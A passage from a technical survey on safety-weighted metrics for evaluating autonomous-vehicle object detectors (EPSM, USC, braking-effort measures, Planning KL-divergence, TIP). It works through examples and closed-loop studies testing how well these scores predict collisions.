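With $V$ in km/h, a 40-year-old pedestrian has a 0.80 probability of serious injury when hit at 50 km/h and 0.34 at 30 km/h. EPSM converts the 0.80 to a severity of 0.64. It counts a probability below 0.5 as no harm to the pedestrian, so the collision at 30 km/h gets a severity below 0.4, although about one in three such collisions would cause serious injury.

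Each object has a weight $w = C \cdot I$. With the worst object first, the object score is

$$S_{obj} = 1-\frac{16w_0+4w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n}{16c_0+4c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n},$$

where $c_i$ is the criticality of object $i$ and found objects add nothing to the numerator. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian above when their criticality is 1, and finds two cars with criticalities of 0.5 and 0.2. The score is 1 − 10.24/18.2, or 0.44. Without the factors of 16 and 4 it would be 0.62. The division has a side effect: if the missed object is the only one in the scene, its criticality cancels and the score is $1-I$, however unlikely the collision.

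EPSM also scores how well the system detects the vehicle's own lane. It combines the object and lane scores with a power mean that gives more weight to the lower one, so an object score of 0.9 and a lane score of 0.3 give 0.39, compared with 0.6 for a plain average. It then adjusts the result for interactions between object and lane errors. If the system misplaces the lane and an undetected car is inside the misplaced lane, the vehicle may steer into the car, so EPSM applies a penalty that grows as the time to collision shrinks. If the system places the lane correctly and the undetected car is in the next lane, EPSM restores part of the deduction.

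Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 accident scenarios from DeepAccident, a simulated dataset, and used a statistical sensor model to generate the detection errors. In one scenario, the system misses a car approaching from the left at a junction. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while the object score falls from 0.74 in the first frame to 0.04 in the 28th. The experiment shows that EPSM responds to a known danger, but it used no real detectors, so it cannot show whether EPSM would rank detectors differently from AP.

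### What a safe box must satisfy

The metrics so far weight whole objects. Liao and colleagues reject weighting by object class, arguing that a car should avoid hitting anything, and instead grade the placement of each detected box. They call their two conditions for a safe box, described earlier, uncompromising spatial constraints (USC). USC limits the box's distance as well as requiring full coverage, because a distant box that is large enough can still cover a near object in the image.

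*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* gives the current formula. With $P$ and $G$ as the predicted and true boxes projected onto the image,

$$\text{USC} = \frac{|P\cap G|}{|G|} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{3} \min\left(1,\frac{g_i}{p_i}\right)\right)^{1/3},$$

where $g_i$ and $p_i$ are the distances from the vehicle to three points on the true and predicted boxes: the nearest point and the two outermost visible corners. The score is 1 if the box meets both conditions.

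For example, a car 4.5 m long is directly ahead, with its rear 20 m from a camera mounted at about half the car's height. If the predicted box is the right size but 1 m too far away, it appears 20/21 as wide and as high as the car, and the distance ratio is also about 20/21. The USC is therefore about (20/21)³, or 0.86. If the box is 1 m too close, the USC is 1. In both cases the IoU is 0.64 and the centre error is 1 m. If the car were 5 m away, the box that is 1 m too far away would have a USC of 0.58, so the same error lowers the USC more for near objects, without any separate weight for distance.

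The evaluator averages USC over the matched boxes of each class and then over classes. NDS-USC is the mean of that result and the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), so missed objects and false alarms affect it only through NDS. On nuScenes, with ordinary training, the camera detector PETR had an NDS of 52.1, while no version of PGD, another camera detector, reached 49. PGD's NDS-USC was 64.2 and PETR's was 64.1, effectively a tie. USC ignores motion, so it penalizes a badly placed box on a parked car beside the road as much as one on a car at the same distance that is about to pull out.

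### Braking and steering effort

Kaul and colleagues express danger in physical units. For a missed object they compute how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. If the object moves at constant speed, with $\Delta v$ the closing speed, $R$ the distance and $t_r$ a reaction time of 0.3 s, the required braking is

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2(R-\Delta v\,t_r)}.$$

If a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s has a stationary car 20 m ahead, the deceleration needed to avoid a collision is 2.9 m/s². At 10 m it is 7.1 m/s², which is emergency braking. The maximum deceleration rate (MDR) is the highest value over all the frames in which the system misses the object. The full version also includes the object's acceleration, so a lead vehicle at the same speed has a score of zero until it starts to brake.

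For a false alarm, Kaul and colleagues multiply the average required braking by the time the phantom object lasts to get the false speed reduction (FSR). In one nuScenes scene, a phantom that required braking at 1.46 m/s² for 12 seconds has an FSR of 17.5 m/s. Another required 6.4 m/s² for only a second and a half, so its FSR is 9.5 m/s. The short one would be more likely to cause a rear-end crash, so FSR measures disruption better than danger. FSR can also exceed the speed a car would lose by braking. The largest value in their results is 200 m/s, because the recorded vehicle never slowed for the phantom and the required braking kept accumulating.

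A third measure, lateral evasion acceleration (LEA), estimates the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object. Two cars, each 1.8 m wide, need 2.3 m between their centres to pass with a safety margin of 0.5 m. If the current offset is 0.7 m, the car must move another 1.6 m sideways, and with 2.5 s left it needs 2 × 1.6/2.5², or 0.5 m/s², a very gentle acceleration. Kaul and colleagues report a missed lead vehicle with the same offset, for which MDR reached its cap of 10 m/s² while LEA was about 0.5 m/s². Steering was a real option only if the next lane was free, which LEA does not check.

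In the earlier comparison on nuScenes cars, CenterPoint lost less speed than AB3DMOT, as measured by total FSR. The order reversed on Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset, where total FSR was 5,315 m/s for AB3DMOT and 12,025 m/s for CenterPoint. A danger-weighted ranking from one dataset may therefore not hold on another.

### A pedestrian at the kerb

A pedestrian stands 3 m to the side of a car's path and 15 m ahead, and the car is travelling at 10 m/s. If the car continues straight, it will not hit the pedestrian, so the time to collision is infinite and a metric based only on that time gives the pedestrian no weight. Ceccarelli and Montecchi's model, with the limits used above, gives the pedestrian a weight of almost exactly 1, but it would give a litter bin in the same place the same weight.

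EPSM handles pedestrians separately. It sets a pedestrian's criticality to 1 if the vehicle is within the distance the pedestrian would cover in four seconds at their current speed. For someone standing still, that distance is zero. Even at a normal walking speed of 1.4 m/s it is only 5.6 m, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.4 s.

Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, assume that any pedestrian could move at 2.8 m/s, a fast walk, in almost any direction, rather than assuming that people continue their current motion. Their metric checks whether the areas the pedestrian and the vehicle could reach overlap. The pedestrian at the kerb counts as critical because they could be in the car's path after 1.1 s, before the car arrives at 1.5 s. Every pedestrian already on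 the road within twice the car's braking distance also counts as critical.

The 2026 study compared the new metric with older ones on DeepAccident. Time to collision identified 3% of the critical pedestrians, with a precision of 0.99. The safety distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety identified 28%, with a precision of 0.61, and the new metric identified 45%, with a precision of 0.96. Time to accident identified 97%, but its precision was only 0.09 because it flagged nearly every pedestrian.

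These figures depend on which objects are truly critical, and no independent record of that exists. Gamerdinger and colleagues therefore generated the labels with two rules, one combining three older metrics and the other based on the areas road users could reach. Under the second rule, a pedestrian's area grows with their current speed, so a person standing still has none. A pedestrian who has not yet stepped off the kerb may therefore not be labelled critical, so the comparison provides little evidence about the case that motivates the metric.

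### Hidden objects and swerving vehicles

A child hidden behind a parked van would get no weight, because Ceccarelli and Montecchi assume that every object is in the sensors' line of sight and the nuScenes protocol drops objects that returned no lidar or radar signal. The van is weighted only for its own position and motion, even though the chance that it hides someone is a reason to slow down.

Including hidden objects creates a different problem, because a low score then mixes the detector's mistakes with the limits of what any sensor on the car could see. Volk and colleagues' simulated motorway has complete labels, so vehicles concealed by other traffic count as misses. Their full tracking system had a recall of 0.13 and a safety score of 0.13 there. Both the mistakes and the sensor limits affect the vehicle's safety, but a better network can fix only the mistakes.

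Roadside sensors can detect objects that a van hides from the car. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* found that adding these sensors raised mAP from 61.9% to 71.1% for objects relevant to the car. The benefit may be larger than this result suggests, because the evaluation excluded all objects fully hidden from the car, where roadside sensors should help most.

In the third hard case, a car has broken down in the oncoming lane, 40 m ahead of our car and 4 m to the left of its path. Another car is approaching in that lane, 55 m ahead, and both moving cars travel at 10 m/s. The oncoming car will reach the broken-down one in 1.5 s. If it then swerves into our lane to get past, the two moving cars will be 25 m apart and 1.25 s from a collision. A system that has missed the broken-down car has no basis for predicting the swerve.

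The limits that gave Ceccarelli and Montecchi their highest scores (25 m, 5 m and 2 s) give both the broken-down car and the oncoming car a weight of 0.36. The formula covers only our car and one object at a time, and neither object is on a collision course with our car. The same holds for the effort-based metrics, although their allowance for sideways acceleration might flag the oncoming car. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* lists intent and interaction among the sources of danger that future work should add. Metrics that run a planner can register such an error if the planner predicts that one vehicle will swerve around another.

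### The objection that the weights are arbitrary

Every formula above contains hand-picked numbers. Volk and colleagues obtained the factors 0.75 and 0.5 by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal steps, and did not use injury data to set the spacing. EPSM counts the worst object 16 times. A developer with 1,500 possible settings could also look for one in which their own detector ranks first.

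The assumed motion matters at least as much. Kaul and colleagues select possible collisions with a filter that assumes both vehicles can accelerate, brake and drift sideways within set limits. It passed 98% of the missed objects in nuScenes, giving 2,946 critical misses. A stricter filter, which predicts a single path for each vehicle, passed 2%, giving 47. The looser filter includes the many off-path vehicles noted earlier, while the stricter one leaves out collisions that begin with a change of course.

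The usual reply is that equal weights are also a choice. In Ceccarelli and Montecchi's model, as the distance limit $D$ grows without bound, $\kappa_d$ approaches 1 for every object, so every combined weight approaches 1 and Critical Average Precision becomes ordinary AP. Using AP therefore means choosing an infinite distance limit, which is harder to defend on safety grounds than a limit of 30 m.

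The reply justifies having weights, but not any particular set of them. One practical advantage of equal weights is that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. Ceccarelli and Montecchi recommend choosing the limits from the requirements of the intended application and then selecting the detector, which gives the same protection if developers fix the limits before testing. Reporting every setting also shows which results depend on the weights. At a matching distance of 0.5 m, the two camera detectors ranked below all seven lidar detectors in all 1,500 combinations, but the order of the top two lidar detectors varied with the weights.

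Learning the weights from data does not remove the choice either. Gamerdinger and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard statistical classifier, to predict which objects are critical. Its F1 score was 0.94 across all road users, against 0.35 for the best existing metric. But they had labeled the training data with their own rules, so the score measures how well the classifier reproduces those rules. They also tuned its decision threshold on the test data, which somewhat inflates the score.

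## Scoring detections by their effect on the planned path

The hand-designed weights could not account for a broken-down car making others swerve, but a planner trained on human driving may have learned this. Planner-centric metrics therefore compare the plan a planner makes from the true scene with the one it makes from the detected scene, and score the detector by how much the two plans differ.

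### Planning KL-divergence

Philion and colleagues introduced the best-known metric of this kind, the Planning KL-divergence (PKL). They trained a neural network to predict where a human-driven car will go next, given the true bounding boxes from the previous two seconds and a map of crossings, walkways and car parks. The network estimates the probability that the car will be in each 0.3 m square around it, up to 60 m ahead, every quarter-second for about four seconds. They trained it on 1.2 million movements by all the labelled cars in the nuScenes training set.

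For a detector $A$ at time $t$,

$$\text{PKL}(A)=\sum_{0<\Delta\le T} D_{KL}\Bigl(p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*_{\le t})\,\Big\|\,p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid A(s_{\le t}))\Bigr).$$

Here $o^*_{\le t}$ are the true objects up to time $t$, $s_{\le t}$ is the sensor data, and $A(s_{\le t})$ are the objects the detector reports from it. The car's position $\Delta$ seconds later is $x_{t+\Delta}$, $p_\theta$ is the probability from the network with trained weights $\theta$, and $T$ is the horizon. The KL-divergence compares two probability distributions:

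$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is 0 if $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows when positions that are likely under $P$ become unlikely under $Q$. A perfect detector has a PKL of 0, and lower values are better.

Suppose a pedestrian is on a crossing ahead, and the car can be in one of three places two seconds from now. One detector misses the pedestrian and another misses a parked car in a side street.

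| Position after two seconds | True scene | Pedestrian missed | Parked car missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the crossing | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Slowing, close to the crossing | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Past the crossing | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Divergence from the true scene | 0 | 2.08 | 0.0015 |

For the missed pedestrian, the sum is 0.80 ln(0.80/0.05) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.15) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.80), or 2.22 + 0 − 0.14 = 2.08. Both detectors missed one object, so they have the same recall, but the divergence is more than a thousand times larger for the one that missed the pedestrian. The full metric sums these values over all time steps and then averages over the dataset.

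Philion and colleagues removed ground-truth boxes one at a time and found that the most important object was not always the nearest. They also placed phantom objects at many points around the car, and PKL rose most for those on the car's most likely path. When they scored MEGVII, a lidar detector, its worst score came when a phantom directly ahead made the truck in front appear to be reversing. One of its best scores came while the car was waiting at a traffic light, even though the detector had reported several people who were not there.

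### The human study and the nuScenes submissions

To test whether PKL matches people's sense of danger, Philion and colleagues showed pairs of two-second animations to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Both animations in a pair showed the same scene with different artificial detection errors, and the workers chose the more dangerous one. The researchers used only pairs that PKL and the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) ranked in opposite order. Across 75 scenes, 79% of the 730 responses matched PKL's ranking rather than NDS's.

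This is moderate evidence. Philion and colleagues doubted that all the workers understood the task, because some comments described collisions that the animations did not show. NDS scores a whole dataset, so the researchers had to approximate it for short clips, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The study shows that people find PKL's ranking more plausible, but it did not measure whether the errors would have led to crashes.

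In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), Guo, Caesar and colleagues computed PKL for every submission to the nuScenes detection challenge. The rank correlation between PKL and mAP was 0.93 across all submissions but only 0.47 among detectors with an mAP above 0.45, so PKL would reorder the leading detectors considerably. Part of this drop is statistical, since correlations usually weaken when a sample contains only similar scores.

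PKL depends on which boxes the planner receives, so the evaluator must set a confidence threshold. For the MEGVII detector, PKL was 1.35 when the threshold for cars was 0, 0.77 when it was 0.3, and 2.61 when it was 0.9. Using a fixed threshold makes PKL closer to the deployed system than AP is, provided that the evaluator uses the vehicle's own threshold. Guo, Caesar and colleagues instead used the threshold with the highest F1 score for each class and detector.

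In their other results, PKL depended strongly on the difficulty of the driving task. At night, MEGVII's mAP fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but its PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30. They suggest that roads at night have fewer objects, especially pedestrians, which makes planning easier. PKL was also much better at car speeds of 10 to 12 m/s (0.37) than at 2 to 4 m/s (1.24), although a collision at the higher speed would do more harm.

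The researchers report these figures as medians over frames to limit the influence of outliers. This makes the ranking more stable, but the outliers are the frames in which detection errors changed the path most, and a safety assessment would need to examine those first.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi found a sharper reversal on 10 nuScenes sequences in *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024). The lidar detector REG had an AP of 0.45 and the camera detector FCOS3D only 0.32, but the mean PKL was 79.0 for REG and 4.1 for FCOS3D. They attribute the gap to size, heading and velocity, which affect the planner but not AP. The result needs checking, because REG's mean PKL is worse than the roughly 55 that a detector reporting nothing gets on the full validation set. A mistake in converting REG's boxes for the planner, such as a wrong heading convention, could also explain its score.

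### Dependence on the planner

The planner may be the cause of a poor PKL. When Guo, Caesar and colleagues placed a ring of phantom cars 3 m around the vehicle, PKL was 217 with ten cars and 179 with thirty. They suggest that the planner looks for a way through moderate traffic but stays still when completely surrounded. The planner also receives no route, so at a junction it cannot predict whether the car will turn left or right.

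Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, argued that PKL cannot separate the detector's weaknesses from the planner's, and that the choice of planner may favour some detectors over others. They replaced the planner with a planning cost that different planners can minimise. The cost rises when the car strays from its lane, brakes or steers hard, or comes close to other road users. They fitted its weights to human driving in 128 nuScenes scenes.

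The gradient of the cost shows how much it would change if an object were in a slightly different place. With $g_a$ as the size of the gradient for object $a$, $m_a$ as the ordinary error on that object and $n$ objects, one version of their weighted metric is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a}\left(1+\frac{g_a}{\sum_b g_b}\right)m_a.$$

In a simulated head-on encounter, two wrong predictions of another vehicle's movement had the same average error of 0.075. The one that veered into the car's path had a gradient of 0.90, and the one that steered away had a gradient of 0.21. The weight in this test was 1 plus any excess over the true path's gradient of 0.57. The dangerous prediction therefore had a weight of 1.33 and the harmless one a weight of 1, which made the harmless prediction's weighted error 25% lower.

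The weights in the formula above always lie between 1 and 2, so the most important object in a scene counts at most twice as much as an irrelevant one. In the earlier example, detector B missed a fifth of the objects in the vehicle's path and would be safer than A only if a miss elsewhere did more than half as much harm as a miss in the path. Under these weights, B would never rank below A, and the two would tie only if every object in the path had weight 2 and every other object had weight 1.

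For detection, Ivanovic and Pavone instead divided the matching distance by $1+g_a$. With a matching distance of 2 m and a gradient of 1, a box must lie within 1 m of the object to count as correct. MEGVII's AP for cars dropped when they applied this rule, so some of its misplaced boxes were on objects that affect planning. A pedestrian with no box still counts as one miss, whatever the gradient.

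Other researchers have applied the same idea to software that predicts how road users will move. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues, 2022) replaces one road user's recorded path with others that the prediction model considers possible and runs the car's controller again for each. The largest change in the controls becomes that road user's weight. If the car would coast past a pedestrian on the recorded path but brake at 3 m/s² on a possible one, the weight is 3. The method needs no gradient, so it works with controllers that contain hand-written rules. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) adjusts the balance between accuracy and variety in the predicted paths according to how critical the scene is, and reports a closer match with driving performance than standard metrics.

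Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, reply that dependence on the planner is not necessarily a drawback, provided that evaluators validate the planner and compare only scores that come from the same one. This seems right for a company assessing its own vehicle, because the harm that a missed object causes depends on how that vehicle plans, although every planner update changes the detector's scores. The objection still applies to public benchmarks, which are not tied to a single vehicle.

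### A changed path is not the same as harm

In the earlier table, the missed pedestrian had a divergence of 2.08. If the detector instead reported a phantom pedestrian at an empty crossing, the two columns of probabilities would swap and the divergence would again be 2.08, even though the first error may kill someone and the second stops the car for no reason. Ceccarelli and Montecchi make the same point about their own use of PKL, noting that it measures distance from the path planned with true objects and that even small differences may be unsafe.

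Li and Yang address this by scoring how errors change the planner's valuation of its options. A utility $U(s,a)$ states how good action $a$ is in situation $s$, and the planner picks the action with the highest expected utility. Let $p$ be the true distribution of situations, $q$ the perceived one and $a^*$ the best action under $p$. The score, called TIP after the paper's title, is

$$\text{TIP}=\min_a\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb{E}_q U(s,a^*)-\mathbb{E}_q U(s,a)\bigr)-\bigl(\mathbb{E}_p U(s,a^*)-\mathbb{E}_p U(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

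The first bracket measures how strongly the planner prefers the right action given what it perceives, and the second measures how strongly it should prefer that action. TIP is therefore the largest loss of preference, and it is never above 0.

In their example, a car 2 m wide can drive on or brake hard to a stop. Hitting a traffic cone has a utility of −10, braking hard −5 and driving past 0. The cone stands well to the left, so driving on is better by 5. If perception places the cone in the car's path, driving on appears worse by 5, and the TIP score is −10. In a variant, the cone is probably in the path and perception reports that it certainly is. Stopping was already better by 1.67, and the error increases that margin to 5. This error scores 0 under TIP. PKL penalises it, because PKL penalises any change in the distribution, even one that strengthens the right decision.

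TIP scores detection errors by their consequences, but it still depends on the planner's utilities, which someone has to pick by hand. With the illustrative values above, the car should drive on whenever the chance of hitting the cone is below 50%, a threshold nobody would accept if the cone were a child.

A second reason to look at utilities is that an error can matter even when it barely changes the planned positions. In an example from Li and Yang, a slow car should brake gently behind another vehicle, but a falsely detected object close in front makes it brake abruptly, with a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of −76.4 m/s³ instead of −0.72. Because the car was slow, its planned positions hardly changed, so PKL stayed small, while TIP measured a large effect.

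The other example is more debatable. TIP heavily penalized two phantom vehicles that appeared close on either side of a car, although the car kept going straight, as it would have done without them. The phantoms did no harm at that moment, but they would have made the car less likely to swerve if something had appeared ahead.

A car waiting at a red light raises the same difficulty for PKL. If the detector misses a pedestrian beside the road, the planner keeps the car still with or without that person, and the divergence is close to 0. If the miss continues until the car moves off, it will affect the score in later frames, but a 20-second recording may end before the light changes. PKL also covers only 60 m of road, which a car at 30 m/s crosses in two seconds. The published version therefore suits city speeds and would leave out many objects that matter on a motorway.

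The KL-divergence can also exaggerate the effect of a detection error. Suppose a stationary car has a 0.98 probability of staying still and a 0.02 probability of creeping forward, and a detection error reduces the probability of creeping forward to one in a million. The divergence is 0.18, more than 100 times that of the missed parked car, though the best action is still to wait. Li and Yang found such cases in the nuScenes results.

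They also criticise the gradient method because a gradient is accurate only for small changes. Suppose the cost of being near an object is $1/d$, with $d$ the distance in metres. If the detector places an object at 0.9 m instead of 1 m, the cost changes by 0.111, and the gradient predicts 0.100. If it places one at 2.5 m instead of 2 m, the cost changes by 0.100, but the gradient predicts 0.125, so the method wrongly ranks the second error as having the greater effect on cost.

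Li and Yang then compared two driving styles at 14 m/s. One limited braking to 4 m/s² and stopped in about 30 m, and the other limited it to 6 m/s² and stopped in about 20 m. For the gentler car, TIP rated missing a stationary obstacle at 30 m as worse than missing one at 20 m, because the car would have hit the nearer obstacle even if it had detected it. PKL rated missing the nearer obstacle as worse. TIP's ranking is right if the only concern is whether a collision happens. But a car that brakes evenly from 14 m/s and needs 30 m to stop would hit an obstacle at 20 m at about 8 m/s, and that reduction in speed matters a great deal to a pedestrian.

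Ten drivers judged which error was worse in 258 pairs of scenes with real detection errors, wherever two metrics disagreed. They agreed with TIP over NDS in 82% of judgements and with TIP over PKL in 61%. The margin over PKL is modest, and Li and Yang used their own company's planner for TIP.

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) introduces Planning-aware Average Precision, whose matching rule uses the clearance a planner needs for a collision-free path instead of overlap or centre distance. This separates safe detection errors from unsafe ones.

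### When the planner disregards what matters

Every metric in this section except the last assumes that the planner, or its cost function, responds to the right things. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) used a simulator to test a planner that takes a list of objects as input. The planner avoided roadworks by reacting to the cones and ignored the warning sign, so it failed to react when the researchers removed the cones. It also swerved for roadworks they had moved to the opposite lane. With this planner, a PKL evaluation would not penalise a detector for missing the sign, but would penalise it for missing a harmless obstacle. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that its driving models performed worse when all surrounding vehicles were removed, although an empty road should be easier.

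This problem is harder to avoid in end-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into a path. Many of them still produce object boxes internally, but developers train perception and planning together, so there is no separate detector to score. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues examined the collisions of one such network, DiffusionDrive, in simulated dangerous scenes built from real recordings. The network had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of the collisions, and a second network, SparseDrive, had done so in 95.8%.

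The threatening vehicle counted as detected at a recall of only 0.5 at distances of 5 to 35 m. The overall figure also combines scenarios with different results. In frontal encounters, DiffusionDrive crashed in 56% of the runs where it had detected the other vehicle and in 79% of those where it had not. Perception errors therefore mattered, but they were rare, and most crashes happened without them.

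A planner-centric metric gives almost no penalty for missing a vehicle that the planning network would drive into whether or not the vehicle is detected. Such a miss adds no harm for this particular car while its planner has that fault, and it is the planner that needs repair. Once the planner is repaired, the detector's misses become dangerous, although the detector has not changed and its earlier score did not reflect this risk.

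Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, test the planner itself by deleting one object from an end-to-end network's internal list and measuring how far the planned path moves, much as Philion and colleagues did by removing boxes. They then compare the object's influence on the path with a plausibility score between 0 and 1, calculated from the object's class, its time to collision and whether it overlaps the corridor the car could drive through. The planner should not be relying on an object with high influence and low plausibility.

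On nuScenes, relevant vehicles influenced SparseDrive's planned path 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones on average. In some individual frames, however, an irrelevant vehicle moved the path as much as a relevant one. Removing the influential but irrelevant objects changed the standard path-error scores by less than 0.1 m, so their influence would not have shown up in those scores.

The plausibility score, like some of the hand-designed weights, can be 0 for a pedestrian standing at the kerb if the kerb lies outside the corridor. A network that slows down for this person would count as relying on an irrelevant object. Guo, Chen and colleagues also propose deleting such objects before the network plans its path, which would remove this pedestrian.

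## Which detection scores predict collisions

The metrics described so far are based on arguments about which errors ought to be dangerous, or on people's opinions of short clips. Neither is evidence that a car crashes less often when its detector scores better. To test this, researchers have to run the same simulated car with several detectors and compare the crashes with the scores. This is a closed-loop test, because the detector's errors change how the car moves, which changes the detector's next input. In an open-loop test on recorded drives, the car follows the human driver's path whatever the detector reports.

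### Sixteen detectors in one simulated car

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) ran what they describe as the first test of how well detection scores predict driving performance. They trained eight lidar detector architectures and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, which gave 16 detectors.

Only the detection of other road users varied. The same tracker linked boxes from frame to frame and estimated each object's speed from its last two positions, and the same planner, PlanT, chose the path. The car received its lane and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator.

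With each detector, a simulated car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km, or 54 km in all, through dense traffic in six towns of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The researchers counted collisions and computed CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. They calculated the detection scores from the logs of the same drives.

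They also tested two planner-centric scores, which compare the path PlanT planned from the true objects with the path it planned from the detected ones. The average displacement is the mean distance between matching points on the two paths, and the final displacement is the distance between their end points.

The table gives the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between each score and each of the two outcomes across the 16 detectors. A value of 1 means the points lie on a straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. Average orientation similarity is a version of average precision (AP) that gives less credit for boxes with the wrong heading.

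| Score | Correlation with collisions | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| AP weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 | lower than for plain AP |
| nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| AP | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| Average orientation similarity | 0.894 | 0.742 |
| Average displacement of the plan | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Final displacement of the plan | 0.653 | 0.703 |

Plain AP predicted collisions almost as well as NDS, which weakens the argument that averages ignore danger. But the best predictor was a score that weights objects by inverse distance, a crude measure of danger that counts an object at 5 m ten times as much as one at 50 m, regardless of speed or direction. Schreier and colleagues suggest that many collisions happen when the detector misses someone directly in front of the car. The same weighting lowered the correlation with the driving score, because it favours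 cautious cars that complete less of the route.

Of the scores tested, the two planner-centric ones predicted collisions worst, even though the planner used to compute them was also driving the car. Average displacement predicted the driving score better than average orientation similarity did, but worse than NDS and AP. Its link with collisions is probably weaker partly because displacement, like Planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures how much the path changes, not whether the change is dangerous. The average also includes every frame, and most frames involve no danger. Schreier and colleagues' result is evidence against path displacement, but they did not test PKL or the gradient and utility methods, which remain unproven.

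### How much sixteen points can tell

If the 16 detectors were independent, the usual 95% interval would run from 0.75 to 0.97 for the NDS correlation of 0.907, and from 0.44 to 0.92 for the average displacement correlation of 0.770. The true uncertainty is larger because the detectors come in pairs with the same architecture. The study shows that the standard scores are useful predictors in this setting, but the data are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.907 from one of 0.903, and the order of the detection scores could easily change with a different set of detectors.

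Comparing half-trained detectors with fully trained ones can widen the range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.90 with collisions, so that it accounts for 81% of the variance in collisions and other factors account for 19%. If a developer compares only good detectors, whose scores spread a quarter as widely, the variance from the score falls to 0.81/16, or 0.051, while the 0.19 from other factors remains. The correlation falls to √(0.051/0.241), or 0.46. The correlation between PKL and mean average precision (mAP) fell by about this much when the comparison covered only the leading nuScenes detectors.

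The crashes are also very frequent. Under the invented limit used earlier, 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, a car averaging 50 km/h would be allowed one collision in 500 million km. One collision in 54 km is about nine million times that rate. Missed detections that cause a crash every few dozen kilometres are probably common and simple, and a score that tracks them may not track the rare failures that remain in a good detector.

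Two features of the design probably raised the correlations. The scores came from the same frames in which the cars crashed, whereas a developer scores a detector on one set of recordings and deploys it elsewhere. The study also counted total collisions in the test, not collisions per kilometre, so a car that stopped for an object that wasn't there and never finished its route had less chance to collide.

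Schreier and colleagues note that using a single planner limits their study, because another planner might rely on different cues. They recommend offline scores for rough comparisons and quick tests of ideas. The time saved is a strong reason to use the scores this way, since scoring a detector took about four minutes and driving the 36 routes took three days on one graphics card.

### The closed-loop test of USC

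USC measures whether a predicted box covers the object as seen from the car. To test it in closed loop, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, put 12 camera detectors into a simulated car that had to park itself while a pedestrian crossed the driveway. The emergency brake engaged fully whenever the detector reported an object within braking range. Each detector made 100 runs, which varied in type of pedestrian, walking speed, timing and lighting.

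The correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS, 0.814 for the mean USC and 0.925 for the average of NDS and USC. The combined score probably did best because NDS and USC cover different failures. In most runs the detector found the pedestrian, and the placement of the box decided the outcome. In others it missed the pedestrian, and only NDS counts those misses.

The ranking is less certain than it looks. With only 12 detectors, the 95% intervals for the correlation are 0.75 to 0.98 for the combined score and 0.21 to 0.91 for mAP. Ten of the 12 were retrained copies of one network, PGD, and the two groups of copies had almost the same average NDS, 50.7 and 50.9. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the one detector with a different design. The collision rates are also noisy. If a detector's true collision rate were 20%, the rate measured over 100 runs would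 usually fall between about 12% and 28%.

The braking rule also suits USC, which gives a full score to a box that is too close, because a car that brakes for such a box never hits anyone in this test. On a road, the box could cause needless braking in front of other traffic, but Liao and colleagues counted only collisions.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, the 2026 paper on USC, repeats these four correlations as its evidence and adds no new closed-loop test of the metric. It uses them to estimate how many collisions roadside sensors would prevent at a busy junction, from a baseline of 5.48 a year. It assumes a correlation of −0.8 between collisions and a distance-sensitive version of mAP. It then multiplies 0.8 by the ratio of the standard deviations (2.34 for collisions and 5 for the score) and by the 7.5 points that the sensors add to the score. The result is 2.81 fewer collisions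 a year, a reduction of 51%.

The paper calls its assumptions strong, and one of them undermines the result. The calculation needs the spread in collision rates between detectors of different quality. The paper uses 2.34, the square root of 5.48, which measures random year-to-year variation at one junction. That variation would exist even if every car had the same detector. As a result, the same 7.5 points prevent half the collisions at this junction and, by the paper's arithmetic, all of them at a junction with 1.44 a year.

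### Scores for whole planners

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine the same question for complete driving systems, whose offline scores rate the planned path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for systems that other researchers had tested both on recorded drives and in the CARLA simulator. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the driving score. Across eight systems, the PDM Score, which combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90.

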